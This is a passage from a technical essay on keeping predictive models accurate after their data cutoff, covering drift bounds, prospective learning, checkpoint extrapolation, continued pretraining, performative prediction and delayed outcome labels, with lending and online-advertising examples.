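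These figures are for the share at the cutoff. If the lender needs the share h months later, it may have moved by another hδ, which is 12 points for a forecast a year ahead. More applications reduce the error from chance but not the error from this later movement. This follows from the two-worlds argument. Suppose the share rises by a point a month after the cutoff in one world and falls by a point a month in the other. After a year the two shares are 24 points apart, so any single forecast is wrong by at least 12 points in one of the worlds, even if the lender knew the share at the cutoff exactly.

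The trade-off gets harder when the newest periods also have incomplete labels, a case that Yin and colleagues analyse.

### Bounds for drifting distributions

The same reasoning works for whole models. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, summarise decades of work on it. Suppose a learner picks a yes-or-no classifier from some family and trains it on the latest r cases. The family's flexibility is its VC dimension, ν, the largest number of points to which it can give every possible combination of labels. The drift limit Δ is the most that the probability of any event can change from one case to the next. Leaving out constant factors, the error is at most

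$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu}{r}} + r\Delta.$$

The first term is again the error from chance, and the second is the error from drift. The best window size r is about (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), which gives an error of about (νΔ)^(1/3), and no method can improve on that rate. For example, if the drift is 0.01 a month and there are 100 cases a month, Δ is 0.0001 per case. For a family with ν = 10, the formula then gives a window of 1,000 cases, or ten months, and an error of around 0.1. A more flexible model needs a longer window, which includes older data.

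This formula requires Δ, which the lender usually doesn't know. Mazzetto and Upfal found a way to choose the window without it. Their algorithm starts with the newest case and repeatedly doubles the window. At each step it compares the latest r cases with the latest 2r and finds the largest difference in average over all the functions it might need to estimate. If chance could explain the difference, it doubles the window again. If not, some of the older cases must come from a noticeably different distribution, and the algorithm stops at r. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the error bound for the best window chosen with full knowledge of the drift. The constant is not small, since their proof multiplies the error from chance by 21.

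*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar guarantee without a window. The method uses wavelets to split a series into ups and downs of different lengths. It shrinks every component, setting those small enough to be noise to zero, then rebuilds the series and takes the last value as its estimate. With the right wavelets, it can follow a steady trend, for which a plain average would need a very short window.

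*Beyond Discrepancy* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) argues that following many older bounds means discarding too much history. Any change in the models' losses affects those bounds, even one that leaves the best model the same. If borrowers simply become harder to predict, every model's loss rises, but the best model doesn't change and the old data remain just as useful. For squared error, slow drift also does less harm than the older bounds suggest, because the penalty grows with the square of the drift. In the phone-app example, adding the squares of the two errors moves the best window from three months to four. The difference is larger when drift is very slow. For a model with one coefficient and a drift of 0.001 per step, Brock and Nagler's formula gives a window of about 100 steps, compared with about 32 from the older formula, again ignoring constants.

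The guarantees from Mazzetto and Upfal and from Baby and colleagues both apply at the end of the window. Neither removes the extra hδ that comes from using the model later.

### Prospective learning

A bound on the speed of change limits how far things can move but not in which direction. Some changes follow a pattern, and a method that learns the pattern can do much better. *Prospective Learning* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of learning such patterns, following an earlier paper of the same name by the Future Learning Collective (2022).

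Standard learning theory assumes that every case comes from one fixed distribution. De Silva and colleagues assume that the data come from a stochastic process, which gives probabilities to whole sequences of cases. The distribution can then change over time, and later cases can depend on earlier ones. Ordinary training returns a single model. A prospective learner returns a sequence of predictors, one for each time after the cutoff T. In practice it can be one model that takes the date as an extra input. Its risk is its expected average loss over the whole future, given the data so far,

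$$R_T(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\limsup_{m\to\infty}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=T+1}^{T+m}\ell\big(f_s(x_s),y_s\big)\;\Big|\;\text{data up to }T\right],$$

where f_s is the predictor for time s. (The "lim sup" is the long-run average, or the highest level it keeps returning to if it never settles.)

The Bayes risk is the lowest risk that any learner could reach with the same data. A family of processes is strongly learnable if some learner, given enough data, gets arbitrarily close to the Bayes risk with probability arbitrarily close to 1. It is weakly learnable if some learner eventually beats chance by a fixed margin.

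Ordinary training can fail on a problem that is strongly learnable. Suppose an event happens with probability 20% on odd days and 80% on even days. A model that ignores the date and always predicts "no" is wrong on 20% of odd days and 80% of even days, or half the time overall, and always predicting "yes" does no better. A model that predicts "no" on odd days and "yes" on even days is wrong only 20% of the time, which is the lowest error rate possible. Ten times as much data would not help the first model, so it fails to learn even in the weak sense.

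In milder cases, a model that ignores the date loses only some of its accuracy. The Future Learning Collective tried two alternating tasks in which the classes changed position, but one fixed dividing line still worked better than chance on both. A model trained on all past data found such a line and then could not improve further.

De Silva and colleagues prove that a method that chooses the sequence of predictors with the lowest loss on past data is a strong learner for a finite family of processes, under two conditions. The candidate sequences must include some that come close to the Bayes risk, and each candidate's average loss on the past must approach its average loss in the future. The second condition provides the link between past and future that is needed according to the two-worlds argument. The theorem also applies only in the limit, as the window of past data grows without end.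 For processes that repeat regularly, De Silva and colleagues can work out how much data is enough, but a lender cannot use the general theorem to tell whether an eleven-year window is long enough.

### Experiments with the date as an input

De Silva and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task and on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). In the artificial task, the correct label was the sign of a number for 20 steps, then the opposite sign for the next 20, and so on. In the image tasks, the meaning of the labels changed every ten steps, cycling through four versions. The networks that received the date came close to the best possible score. On the artificial task, their error fell towards zero, compared with 50% for guessing. Three methods without the date did far worse, including one that trained on all past data and one that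 kept adjusting to the latest eight examples.

This is good evidence that the date can help, but the test suited the method. De Silva and colleagues fed in the date as pairs of waves with periods of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 50 steps. Both kinds of task repeated every 40 steps, so one pair had exactly the right period. The other methods also had to use one fixed model after the cutoff, whereas in practice the method that adjusts to recent examples would keep adjusting. When the tasks followed a random process with a stable long-run mix, the date gave no advantage.

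*Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, shows that results depend heavily on how the date enters the model. It compared waves with powers of time (t, t², t³ and so on) on two artificial tasks, one that alternated and one that moved steadily in one direction. Waves did best on the alternating task, where powers failed, and powers did best on the steady one. Choosing between them means assuming either a cycle or a trend. The paper also found that the method worked when examples arrived irregularly. The method needed nearly ten times as many examples when it could use each one only once.

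A second follow-up, *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control* (Bai, Acharyya and colleagues, 2025), extends the theory to learners whose actions affect what happens next. The researchers again prove that the method is optimal in the long run and leave open how much data it needs. In their test, an agent moves along a track of seven squares, and rewards alternate between two of them. Their method learned far faster than standard reinforcement-learning methods, even those given the time as an input. But the rewards followed a fixed schedule whatever the agent did, so the experiment doesn't cover cases like lending, where a lender's decisions can change how borrowers behave.

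### Can language models continue a pattern?

De Silva and colleagues also claimed in 2024 that language models "may not be good prospective learners". They gave two small models, Llama-7B and Gemma-7B, up to 100 zeros and ones, described the kind of process that produced them, and asked for the 20 most likely outcomes to come next. Longer sequences did not improve the predictions. But the models did badly even when the process didn't change over time, and they couldn't imitate a coin that lands on one side 75% of the time. They struggled with random sequences in general, so the test provides little evidence about how well language models handle change.

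Language models did better in later studies. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that they came close to the theoretical optimum on sequences governed by a hidden state that changes at random. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used games of rock-paper-scissors in which a player's move followed from the opponent's last one. Given the true history, DeepSeek Reasoner predicted the next move correctly 93.3% of the time, GPT-5 82.5% and GPT-5-mini 54.2%.

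Longer histories did not help with every task. When Wang and colleagues asked seven models to name the players' strategies, accuracy did not improve between 100 and 1,000 rounds and often fell, although a standard statistical method identified every strategy from the same records. The 2024 claim is too broad for current models, but all these tests use a rule that stays the same, so they show only whether a model can find a pattern in its prompt and cannot show whether the pattern will last.

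### Which changes are predictable

Trends and cycles are predictable if they continue and the data cover enough time to reveal them. Suppose a lender's default rate has risen for five years. That could be a trend that will continue or the first half of a ten-year cycle that is about to turn down, and both may fit the data equally well. Thirty years of data would cover three full cycles and could show which it is, but only if lending still works as it did 30 years ago.

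Even a known pattern may help only for a while. Take a process with two states that switches with probability 90% at every step. Anyone who knows the current state can predict the next one with 90% accuracy. Five steps ahead the best possible accuracy is 66%, and ten steps ahead it is 55%, barely better than a coin flip. Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, gives this limit a general form. The most that any method can reduce its average log loss h steps ahead is

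$$F(h) = H(Y_{T+h}) - H(Y_{T+h}\mid \text{what is known at } T),$$

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For the two-state process, F is 0.37 one step ahead and 0.006 ten steps ahead. A better model can't raise F, though more information about the case may.

F doesn't always fall steadily as the horizon lengthens. Sales of winter coats may be easier to predict twelve months ahead than six, because the same month last year is a good guide. Catt treats F as a fixed property of each horizon only when the process is stationary, meaning that its probabilities don't change over time. Estimating F from past data therefore means assuming that the old patterns still hold.

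Sudden changes are harder. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*, a 2026 paper, considers a learner that knows the averages before and after a jump but not when the jump will come. Even this learner will often switch when nothing has changed if it reacts to the first odd result, and if it waits for stronger evidence, it makes errors in the meantime. The wait grows with the inverse square of the jump's size, so a jump half as large takes about four times as long to confirm. A lender would have to add this wait to the years it takes for defaults to arrive.

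Some sudden changes are easy to foresee, however. If a legislature passes a law in November that takes effect in January, a model with a December cutoff can have the full text. But training data can't show the effect of a cause that was never present in the period it covers and that nobody has announced. As of 2019, insurance records contained many winters of flu, and a model could learn that cycle, but they contained no COVID-19. The Future Learning Collective conjectured that some sequences are too complex to learn from any finite amount of data, but it proposed no measure of complexity that a developer could use to identify them in advance.

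*Temporal Generalization* (2025) tested ways to project models forward in time on several datasets and found none that was reliably better than using the latest model. The paper concludes that progress depends more on finding reasonable assumptions about how the data change than on new algorithms. Past data can refute such an assumption but can't prove that it will keep holding. For example, a developer might assume that the share of app users changes by at most one point a month. A past jump of eight points in a month would show that this is wrong, but even if the share stayed within the limit for ten years, it may still exceed it in the first month after the cutoff.

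## Methods for keeping a model accurate after its cutoff

Methods for keeping a model accurate after its cutoff rely on different assumptions about how later data will resemble earlier data. A developer can look for relations that held in every past period and expect them to hold in the next one. A developer can also extrapolate the trend in the parameters of past models, or train on simulated drift in the hope that real drift is similar. Collecting newer data shortens the period over which the assumption must hold, but it costs money and the period soon grows again.

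### Relations that held in every past period

Suppose income predicts default in the same way every year from 2016 to 2026, while use of the phone app goes with low risk in some years and high risk in others. A lender might prefer a model that relies on income and ignores the app. One way to look for such a model is invariant risk minimization (IRM), which transforms the inputs so that a single final formula is the best choice in every past period. GroupDRO instead picks the model with the lowest loss in its worst past period, and Deep CORAL penalises differences between periods in how the transformed inputs vary together.

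Madaan, Chopra and Cho tested all three in *Temporal Generalization*, on four datasets from the Wild-Time collection. On every dataset, the three methods were less accurate in later years than ordinary training on all the past data. On yearbook portraits, for example, ordinary training scored 92.1%, Deep CORAL 88.6% and GroupDRO 86.4%. This is probably because these methods discard useful information. If app users are risky this year, that is useful for judging next year's loans, even if they were safe in 2018.

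### Continuing the path of past parameters

A lender that fits a new model every year builds up a series of checkpoints, which are saved sets of parameters θ₁, …, θ_t. Three simple formulas turn them into parameters for a later date:

$$\text{averaging:}\quad \tilde\theta=\sum_i \alpha_i\theta_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,\ \ \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

$$\text{shrinking:}\quad \tilde\theta=\alpha\,\theta_t,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

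$$\text{extrapolating:}\quad \tilde\theta=\theta_t+\alpha\,\frac{\theta_t-\theta_{t-\Delta}}{\Delta}$$

Averaging makes sense if the differences between checkpoints are mostly noise. Shrinking pulls the latest parameters towards zero, which usually makes the predictions less confident. Extrapolating assumes that the latest change will continue. The fraction is the change per period, and α is the number of periods to extrapolate. Suppose the coefficient for app use was 0.2 in 2024, 0.3 in 2025 and 0.4 in 2026. An equal average gives 0.3, shrinking by 5% gives 0.38, and extrapolating by one year gives 0.5.

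With a neural network, subtracting one checkpoint from another may produce nonsense. Take a tiny network with two hidden units, f(x) = a₁h(w₁x) + a₂h(w₂x), where h is a fixed curve, and suppose that two separate training runs end like this:

| | w₁ | w₂ | a₁ | a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2025 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Trained on 2026 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Extrapolated by one year | 5 | −1 | −3 | 3 |

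The two trained networks compute the same function, h(x) − h(3x), but their hidden units are in swapped positions. Averaging their weights gives a network that outputs zero for every input, and extrapolating them gives one that computes something quite different from both. Large networks have an enormous number of such equivalent arrangements, and random starting values can also lead to solutions that differ in other ways. The weights of separately trained networks therefore need not follow a smooth path, even when the data change smoothly.

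Linear regression avoids this problem because it normally has a single best set of coefficients. In an artificial test where the true coefficients followed a smooth curve, Madaan and colleagues found that extrapolation worked well for linear regression and badly for a small neural network. Starting each period's training from the previous period's parameters helps with networks because it keeps neighbouring checkpoints close together.

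### A test without future data

Earlier work had reported success extrapolating language models, but it used unlabelled text from the target period and labelled future examples to choose α. Madaan and colleagues allowed no future data, even for tuning. They tried different values of α on older checkpoints to produce parameters for the current period, then kept the value that scored best on current data.

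Two of their tasks used news articles from 2012 to 2016. The models, versions of T5 with 70 million and 770 million parameters, had to predict text or write summaries. The researchers made a new checkpoint every month and tested it on the following 12 months. The other four tasks used smaller classifiers and looked three to ten years ahead. These are the average percentages of correct answers in the later years:

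| | Portraits | Headlines | Paper subjects | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| Average of past checkpoints | 87.3 | 68.8 | 41.1 | 28.6 |
| Extrapolation | 81.8 | 66.3 | 40.7 | 12.5 |
| Ordinary training on all past data | 92.1 | 69.4 | 42.8 | 32.8 |
| EWC | 92.8 | 70.1 | 43.2 | 18.0 |

No method consistently beat the latest model. EWC, which limits parameter changes, was 0.2 points ahead on portraits and 14 points behind on satellite images. Shrinking made no real difference on these four tasks, because the best α was 1. On news it helped slightly, lowering the small T5 model's two-year average perplexity on summaries from 7.58 to 7.56, while extrapolation raised it to 9.27. Even when the researchers broke their own rule and tuned extrapolation on future data, the best α was often below one or even negative, meaning that a step backwards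 worked better than a step forwards.

The "latest model" in this test had been trained on the whole history in order, because each checkpoint started from the one before. Its success supports regular updating but does not show that old data are useless. The test also leaves open whether more elaborate forecasts of parameters could work. Some researchers train a second network to predict the parameters of the first, but Madaan and colleagues left such methods out because they require too much computation for large models and more checkpoints than most datasets can provide.

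### Learning from simulated drift

*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that takes tables as input. A user gives it all the past examples with their dates and labels, plus the new cases. It returns predictions in a single pass, without any training on the user's data.

The model gets this ability from training on about 30 million artificial datasets. To make each one, a program generates a random network of causes and effects, in which weights set how strongly each variable depends on a few others. A second random network takes the date as input and changes a few of those weights over time. The program then picks some variables as inputs and one as the label. Training rewards correct predictions for held-out cases, so the model learns to recognise drift in the past data and project it forward.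 The approach assumes that real drift resembles the simulated kind, in which only a few causal links change.

Helli and colleagues tested the model on 18 datasets, 8 artificial and 10 real, and compared it with the best of the other methods:

| Tested on later periods | Best other method | Drift-Resilient TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, artificial data | 0.665 | 0.754 |
| Accuracy, real data | 0.712 | 0.736 |
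| AUC, artificial data | 0.749 | 0.844 |
| AUC, real data | 0.820 | 0.822 |

Across all 18 datasets, AUC rose from 0.786 to 0.832, but nearly all of the gain came from the artificial data. On real data, AUC rose by 0.002, which is well within the margin of error, but accuracy improved and the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 0.083 to 0.062. The drift training therefore seems to have made the probabilities more realistic without ranking the cases any better. On real data from the training period, the model did slightly worse than the ordinary TabPFN, which learned from simulations without drift.

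These results are compatible with those of Madaan and colleagues, whose formulas used only a series of parameters. Drift-Resilient TabPFN used the dated examples themselves, which contain more information about how the world was changing. Its tables were also small, and it does not scale to large ones, whereas the T5 experiments used millions of words a month. Almost half of its tests used artificial data, in which the pattern of change is easier to find. On real data, neither study found a large, dependable gain from projecting change forward.

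### How much history to keep

A developer who retrains regularly must still decide how far back the training data should go. Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When the Past Misleads*, first studied this with artificial data, extending the training window backwards one period at a time and testing on the newest period. When only the mix of inputs had changed, old data did no harm. When the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed, performance held steady at first, then kept falling as the window grew. If that relation had changed for only one group of people, old data made predictions worse for that group and better for the others.

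They then used the records of 1.3 million students who entered 23 US community colleges between 2010 and 2021 to predict whether a new student would return the following autumn. Every training window ended in 2020, and the test set was the students who entered in 2021. Adding older years improved performance modestly and steadily at some colleges and made little difference at others. At the rest, performance improved at first and then declined as the window grew.

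The reason is less clear. Across all the colleges, Yao and colleagues found no significant link between their measures of shift and performance. They found a clear negative effect of changes in the input–outcome relation only after they sorted the training sets by size and looked at the largest third. The study is a good reason to try several window lengths, but it gives no rule for choosing one. Keeping only the newest data can also be a mistake. On Helli and colleagues' ten small real datasets, CatBoost (a popular method based on decision trees) had an AUC of 0.794 on later periods when it trained on all earlier periods and 0.752 when it trained on only the most recent of them.

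A compromise is to train on the whole history and then fine-tune, which means briefly continuing the training on the newest data. In *Seq-to-Final*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2024) compared 16 methods on sequences of images that they had rotated, tinted or relabelled step by step, and on yearbook portraits grouped by decade. Each sequence had only a few thousand labelled images from its final period. Fine-tuning after training on the pooled history often did well, and methods that used the order of the earlier periods gained nothing further. The model that finished its training on the newest data also did well in the tests by Madaan and colleagues. Ending with the newest data seems to matter more than how a model is trained on the older data. This is a problem for lenders, because their newest loans have the least complete labels.

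### Retraining and continued pretraining

Retraining from scratch replaces every parameter. This takes little compute for a typical credit model but a great deal for a large language model. Continued pretraining takes less compute because it starts from the old parameters and trains only on additional text. It can cause forgetting, because parameters that change to fit the new text may fit the old text less well.

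In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) compared updating a model with retraining it from scratch, using 114 releases of Common Crawl from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained language models with 3 billion parameters on the first release and updated them on each later one. They also trained seven models from scratch, one for about every two years of releases. The best all-round update scheme took half of its training text from the new month and half from all earlier months, a method called replay. It also made smaller and smaller changes to the parameters with later releases. The scheme used 440 billion tokens in total, compared with 1.16 trillion for the seven retrained models, so retraining took about 2.6 times as much computing.

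The next table shows each approach's average loss minus that of a model trained from scratch on all months up to July 2024 (lower is better).

| | Text older than the model's cutoff | Text from the month of the test | Text newer than the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated on new text only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Updated with half replay | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retrained every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

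Replay almost eliminated forgetting. On current text, the model updated with replay also did better than the retrained models, partly because it was never more than a month old, while a retrained model could be almost two years old. Retraining was also at a disadvantage because most of the retrained models had been trained on far fewer tokens than the updated model had by the same date. When Li and colleagues matched the number of tokens at each date, retraining did better. Continued pretraining therefore saves computing but does not produce a better model from the same amount of text.

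The last column matters most for use after the cutoff, and it hardly varies between approaches. Every approach did much worse on text newer than its cutoff. Updating moves the cutoff forward but does little to slow the model's loss of accuracy once the updates stop.

The right amount of replay depends on the subject. Replay helped with questions about mathematics and with the manual for NumPy, a software library that has existed in some form since 1995. It hurt performance on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, and on the manual for PyTorch, a library from 2016, because much of the replayed text was out of date or older than PyTorch. For NumPy, retraining from scratch remained clearly better than any form of updating.

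A model can also be slow to gain new knowledge from new text. Li and colleagues found that a model's knowledge of a given month's Wikipedia often peaked years after it had trained on that month's crawl. They suggest that Common Crawl may pick up Wikipedia's pages late. Their experiments covered only pretraining, so a developer who updates a finished chatbot this way would probably have to repeat at least some of the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

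### Retrieving recent documents

Retrieval gives a model new information without changing its parameters. When a user asks a question, a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. Operators can update the document collection within minutes, using far less computation than training requires, but every answer requires a search and a longer prompt.

In the tests on amended German law, both models did far better when they had the current text. But a search system may return the old version of a statute, or nothing, and the model then relies on what it learned in training.

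Retrieval also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the model still interprets new information the way it learned to in training. Similarly, a lender's model could take the current unemployment rate as an input every month, but its formula would still treat 6% unemployment as it affected borrowers in the training window. And retrieval can supply only consequences that somebody has already recorded, so a lender in 2027 couldn't use it to find out which of that year's borrowers will default in 2033.

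### When the model changes its own data

A model's predictions can change the outcomes it is trying to predict, a possibility the discussion so far has left out. For example, a lender that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, and the extra cost can push the borrower into default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and study what happens when a developer keeps retraining on the resulting data.

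Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises when the lender uses a model with parameters θ. Each round of retraining fits a new model to the data that the last one helped to produce:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_k)}\,\ell(\theta;z).$$

A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged. Its parameters θ_S have the lowest loss on the data that arise from its own use:

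$$\theta_S=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_S)}\,\ell(\theta;z).$$

This example adapts one from Perdomo and colleagues to very risky lending, using invented numbers. A lender serves two equally large groups of borrowers. If it treated everyone alike, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would default. But the lender charges more to the group with the higher predicted risk, and for every percentage point a group's predicted default rate is above or below 50%, its true default rate rises or falls by 0.2 points.

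| | Predicted rate, group A | Resulting rate, group A | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% | 62% | 0.2360 |
| Second model | 62% | 62.4% | 0.2346 |
| Third model | 62.4% | 62.48% | 0.2344 |
| Stable point | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| Lowest possible loss | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

Group B's results mirror group A's. Retraining quickly approaches the stable point, where the predicted risk matches the actual default rate. The model in the bottom row has a lower loss than the model at the stable point, even though it overstates group A's risk by more than three points. This is because its predictions push the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes the outcomes more certain and therefore easier to predict.

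Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish between learning (fitting the data as they are) and steering (moving people towards outcomes that suit the model). Retraining only fits the data. At the stable point, the lender's data don't show that a different model would have a lower loss, because borrowers have never responded to that model. Reaching the lowest loss isn't necessarily desirable either, since in this example the lender would do so by causing more defaults in group A.

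Retraining doesn't always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here ε measures how strongly the model affects the data. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, the resulting distributions are at most εd apart. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average amount that cases must move to turn one into the other. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data change, and γ is the smallest curvature of the loss around its minimum.

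In the proof, changing the deployed model by d moves the data by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, its minimum, which is the next model, moves by at most (εβ/γ)d. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings the model closer to the stable point. When the model's influence on the data is weak, the stable point is also close to the parameters with the lowest possible loss, because the distance between them is at most proportional to ε/γ.

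When the condition fails, a stable point may not exist. Suppose drivers crowd onto a road when the forecast is for light traffic and avoid it when the forecast is for heavy traffic. If the forecaster always predicts what happened last time, the forecasts will alternate forever. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that the guarantee fails if any of its assumptions does. The theorem generally doesn't cover large neural networks, because their loss lacks the required minimum curvature, but retraining them may still converge in practice.

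Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can converge even when the model's influence is strong. Suppose the average outcome is s(x) + b·f(x), where s(x) is the part that doesn't depend on the model, f(x) is the deployed prediction and b is the strength of its influence. With squared error and a penalty λ on large predictions, retraining gives

$$f_{k+1}(x)=\frac{s(x)+b\,f_k(x)}{1+\lambda}.$$

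If b is 1.5 and there is no penalty, the model's influence compounds and the predictions grow without limit. With a penalty of λ = 1, the distance from the final value shrinks by a quarter each round, and the predictions settle at 2s(x), twice the model-independent part. They still rank cases correctly, which may be enough for a video site that only has to put the best videos first, but a lender needs the actual probabilities to set interest rates. If the model's influence differs from one borrower to another, even the ranking can be wrong.

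The same reasoning applies to language models that train partly on text written by earlier models. Hardt proves that if a fixed share of each round's data is human text, the gap between the model and that text shrinks by that share every round. With 10% human text, the gap halves in about seven rounds. If the developer also keeps all the old generated text and adds to it at the same 10% rate, each further halving takes about a thousand times as many rounds as had already passed. Both results assume unlimited data and human writing that doesn't change.

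These theorems describe convergence in rounds, not years. In the lending example, the third model is very close to the stable point, but a lender that waits seven years for each round of labels would need 14 years to get from the first model to the third.

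## Learning from outcomes that have not all arrived

Late outcomes can mislead a model even if the world doesn't change. Online advertising is a good place to study this problem because the delays last days or weeks, so researchers can soon check a correction against the actual outcomes.

Advertisers often pay only when someone who clicked on their ad takes a further step, usually a purchase, called a conversion. The company that places the ads trains a model to estimate each click's chance of converting, and uses the estimate to decide how much to bid for ad space. When it trains the model, many clicks have not yet led to a conversion but still might.

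Most of the studies below use records from Criteo, an advertising company. The dataset contains about 16 million samples from a 60-day period (Yang and Zhan, 2024, *Criteo Conversion Logs*) and counts a conversion if it comes within 30 days of the click. Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, found that 30% of the conversions in this dataset came within an hour of the click, but half took more than a day and 13% took more than two weeks.

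### Pending clicks counted as negatives

Suppose that 10% of clicks convert, on average ten days after the click. Suppose also that the delay is exponential, meaning that a future buyer who hasn't bought yet has the same chance of buying on each new day. If a company records every pending click as a negative and traffic is steady, a campaign that has run for 30 days will show a conversion rate of 6.8%, and one that began five days ago will show 2.1%. Both actually convert at 10%, so a company that bids in proportion to the recorded rates would offer about a fifth of the right price for the new one.

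For clicks with inputs x, the recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of conversions that have already arrived:

$$P(\text{recorded conversion}\mid x)=P(\text{converts}\mid x)\times P(\text{already seen}\mid \text{converts},x).$$

The last factor, the maturity of those clicks, can't exceed 1, so the error is always in the same direction. More clicks of the same ages would not reduce the error.

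### Whether and when

*Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) handles delayed conversions by fitting two models together. One gives the probability p(x) that a click ever converts. The other gives the rate λ(x) at which eventual conversions arrive, so their average delay is 1/λ(x). If the delay is exponential, a share e^(−λ(x)*a*) of the clicks that will convert are still pending *a* days after the click.

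A conversion seen t days after the click requires that the click converts, which has probability p, and that the delay is t, which has probability density λe^(−λt). The contribution to the likelihood is therefore

$$p\,\lambda e^{-\lambda t}.$$

A click that is still pending after a days may never convert, which has probability 1 − p, or may convert later, which has probability pe^(−λa). The model has to allow for both:

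$$1-p+p\,e^{-\lambda a}.$$

Training chooses the parameters that make the product of all these terms as large as possible. For a brand-new click, a is zero and the pending term equals 1 whatever p is, so the click has no influence. As a grows, the term approaches 1 − p, the term for an ordinary negative, so training gradually comes to treat the pending click as a negative.

With p = 0.10 and an average delay of ten days, the formulas give:

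| Days since the click | Clicks that have converted | Chance that a pending click still converts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.6% |

The figure of 6.3% at five days is the share of clicks that will convert later, 6.1%, divided by the share still pending, 96.1%. One way to fit the model is to count each five-day-old pending click as 6.3% of a conversion and 93.7% of a negative, refit both models, recalculate the chances, and repeat until the results stop changing. The company then uses only p to set its bids. The estimate of later conversions comes from older clicks, because nobody has observed those conversions yet.

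According to *Display advertising* (Safari, Altman and Loughin, 2017), the model assumes that the probability of conversion stays fixed over time, that a conversion can't be undone, and that almost no conversions come after the window ends. It also assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution, which the Criteo data do not quite fit. Yasui and colleagues found that conversions in those data rise and fall in a 24-hour cycle, because people browse more at certain hours.

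The model is also slow to fit. Safari and colleagues suggest a faster method, which trains on the provisional labels and then corrects for maturity. In the example, 3.9% of five-day-old clicks have converted and their maturity is 39%, so the corrected rate is 3.9% ÷ 0.39 = 10%. This method still needs a good estimate of the delay, and they warn that the usual estimate can be quite biased when most cases are pending.

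### Few outcomes or slow outcomes

When follow-up is short, the data can't separate the probability of conversion from its speed. If λa is small, 1 − e^(−λa) is close to λa, so the share of clicks that have converted after a days is about

$$p\,(1-e^{-\lambda a})\approx p\lambda a.$$

Only the product pλ matters. It is 0.01 a day both for the campaign above and for one in which half of all clicks convert, after an average delay of 50 days.

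| Converted after | p = 10%, average delay 10 days | p = 50%, average delay 50 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.95% | 0.99% |
| 5 days | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| 30 days | 9.5% | 22.6% |
| Any length of time | 10% | 50% |

After one day, 10,000 clicks would produce about 95 conversions in one campaign and 99 in the other. Chance alone moves such counts by about ten. The timing of the conversions adds a little information, since 51.2% of the first day's conversions come in the first 12 hours in the faster campaign and 50.2% in the slower one. The company would need roughly 10,000 conversions from about a million clicks to detect that difference reliably, and even then the daily browsing cycle could easily hide it.

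Only the assumption that delays are exponential makes it possible to tell the two campaigns apart on the first day. Without some assumption about the shape of the delay distribution, the data can't be used to estimate how many conversions will come after the longest follow-up. A thousand clicks watched for 30 days look the same whether the remaining users never buy or a tenth of them buy on day 60.

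Medical statisticians met this problem decades earlier. In 1949, Boag analysed the survival of 121 women with breast cancer and concluded that treatment had permanently cured some of them. Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, trace the field of cure models to that work. These models write the probability of dying from the disease by time t as

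$$F^*(t)=p\,F(t),$$

where p is the share of patients who are not cured and F describes how soon they die. Chapelle's model has the same form, with purchases in place of deaths, and the users who never buy correspond to the cured.

Maller and colleagues estimate the cured share in Boag's data from a Kaplan–Meier curve. At each time of death, this method divides the number of deaths at that time by the number of patients still under observation, so each patient counts for as long as she was followed. The curve levels off at about 30% survival (95% confidence interval 19% to 48%). It is nearly flat after 90 months, apart from one death at about 121 months.

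Follow-up must be long enough before a flat stretch can show that deaths have stopped. In the 1990s, Maller and Zhou defined "sufficient follow-up" as a longest possible follow-up at least as long as the longest possible time to death among uncured patients. Maller and colleagues explain that if follow-up is shorter, it is hard to tell from the data whether a group is cured or its deaths will come later. Many combinations of p and F then fit almost equally well.

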